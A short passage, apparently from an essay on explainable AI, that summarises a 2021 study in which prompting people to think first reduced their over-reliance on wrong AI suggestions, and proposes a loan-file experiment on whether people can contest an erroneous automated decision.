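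Changing how people receive advice may help them more than explaining it does. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants that compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, for example by deciding for themselves first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but participants liked the most effective ones least.

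All of these participants were using a model to make or predict decisions, whereas A is affected by one. A more relevant experiment would give people a loan file with a planted error and a letter that either names the repayment score or lists the missed payments behind it. Researchers could then count how many people in each group found the error and successfully challenged the decision.
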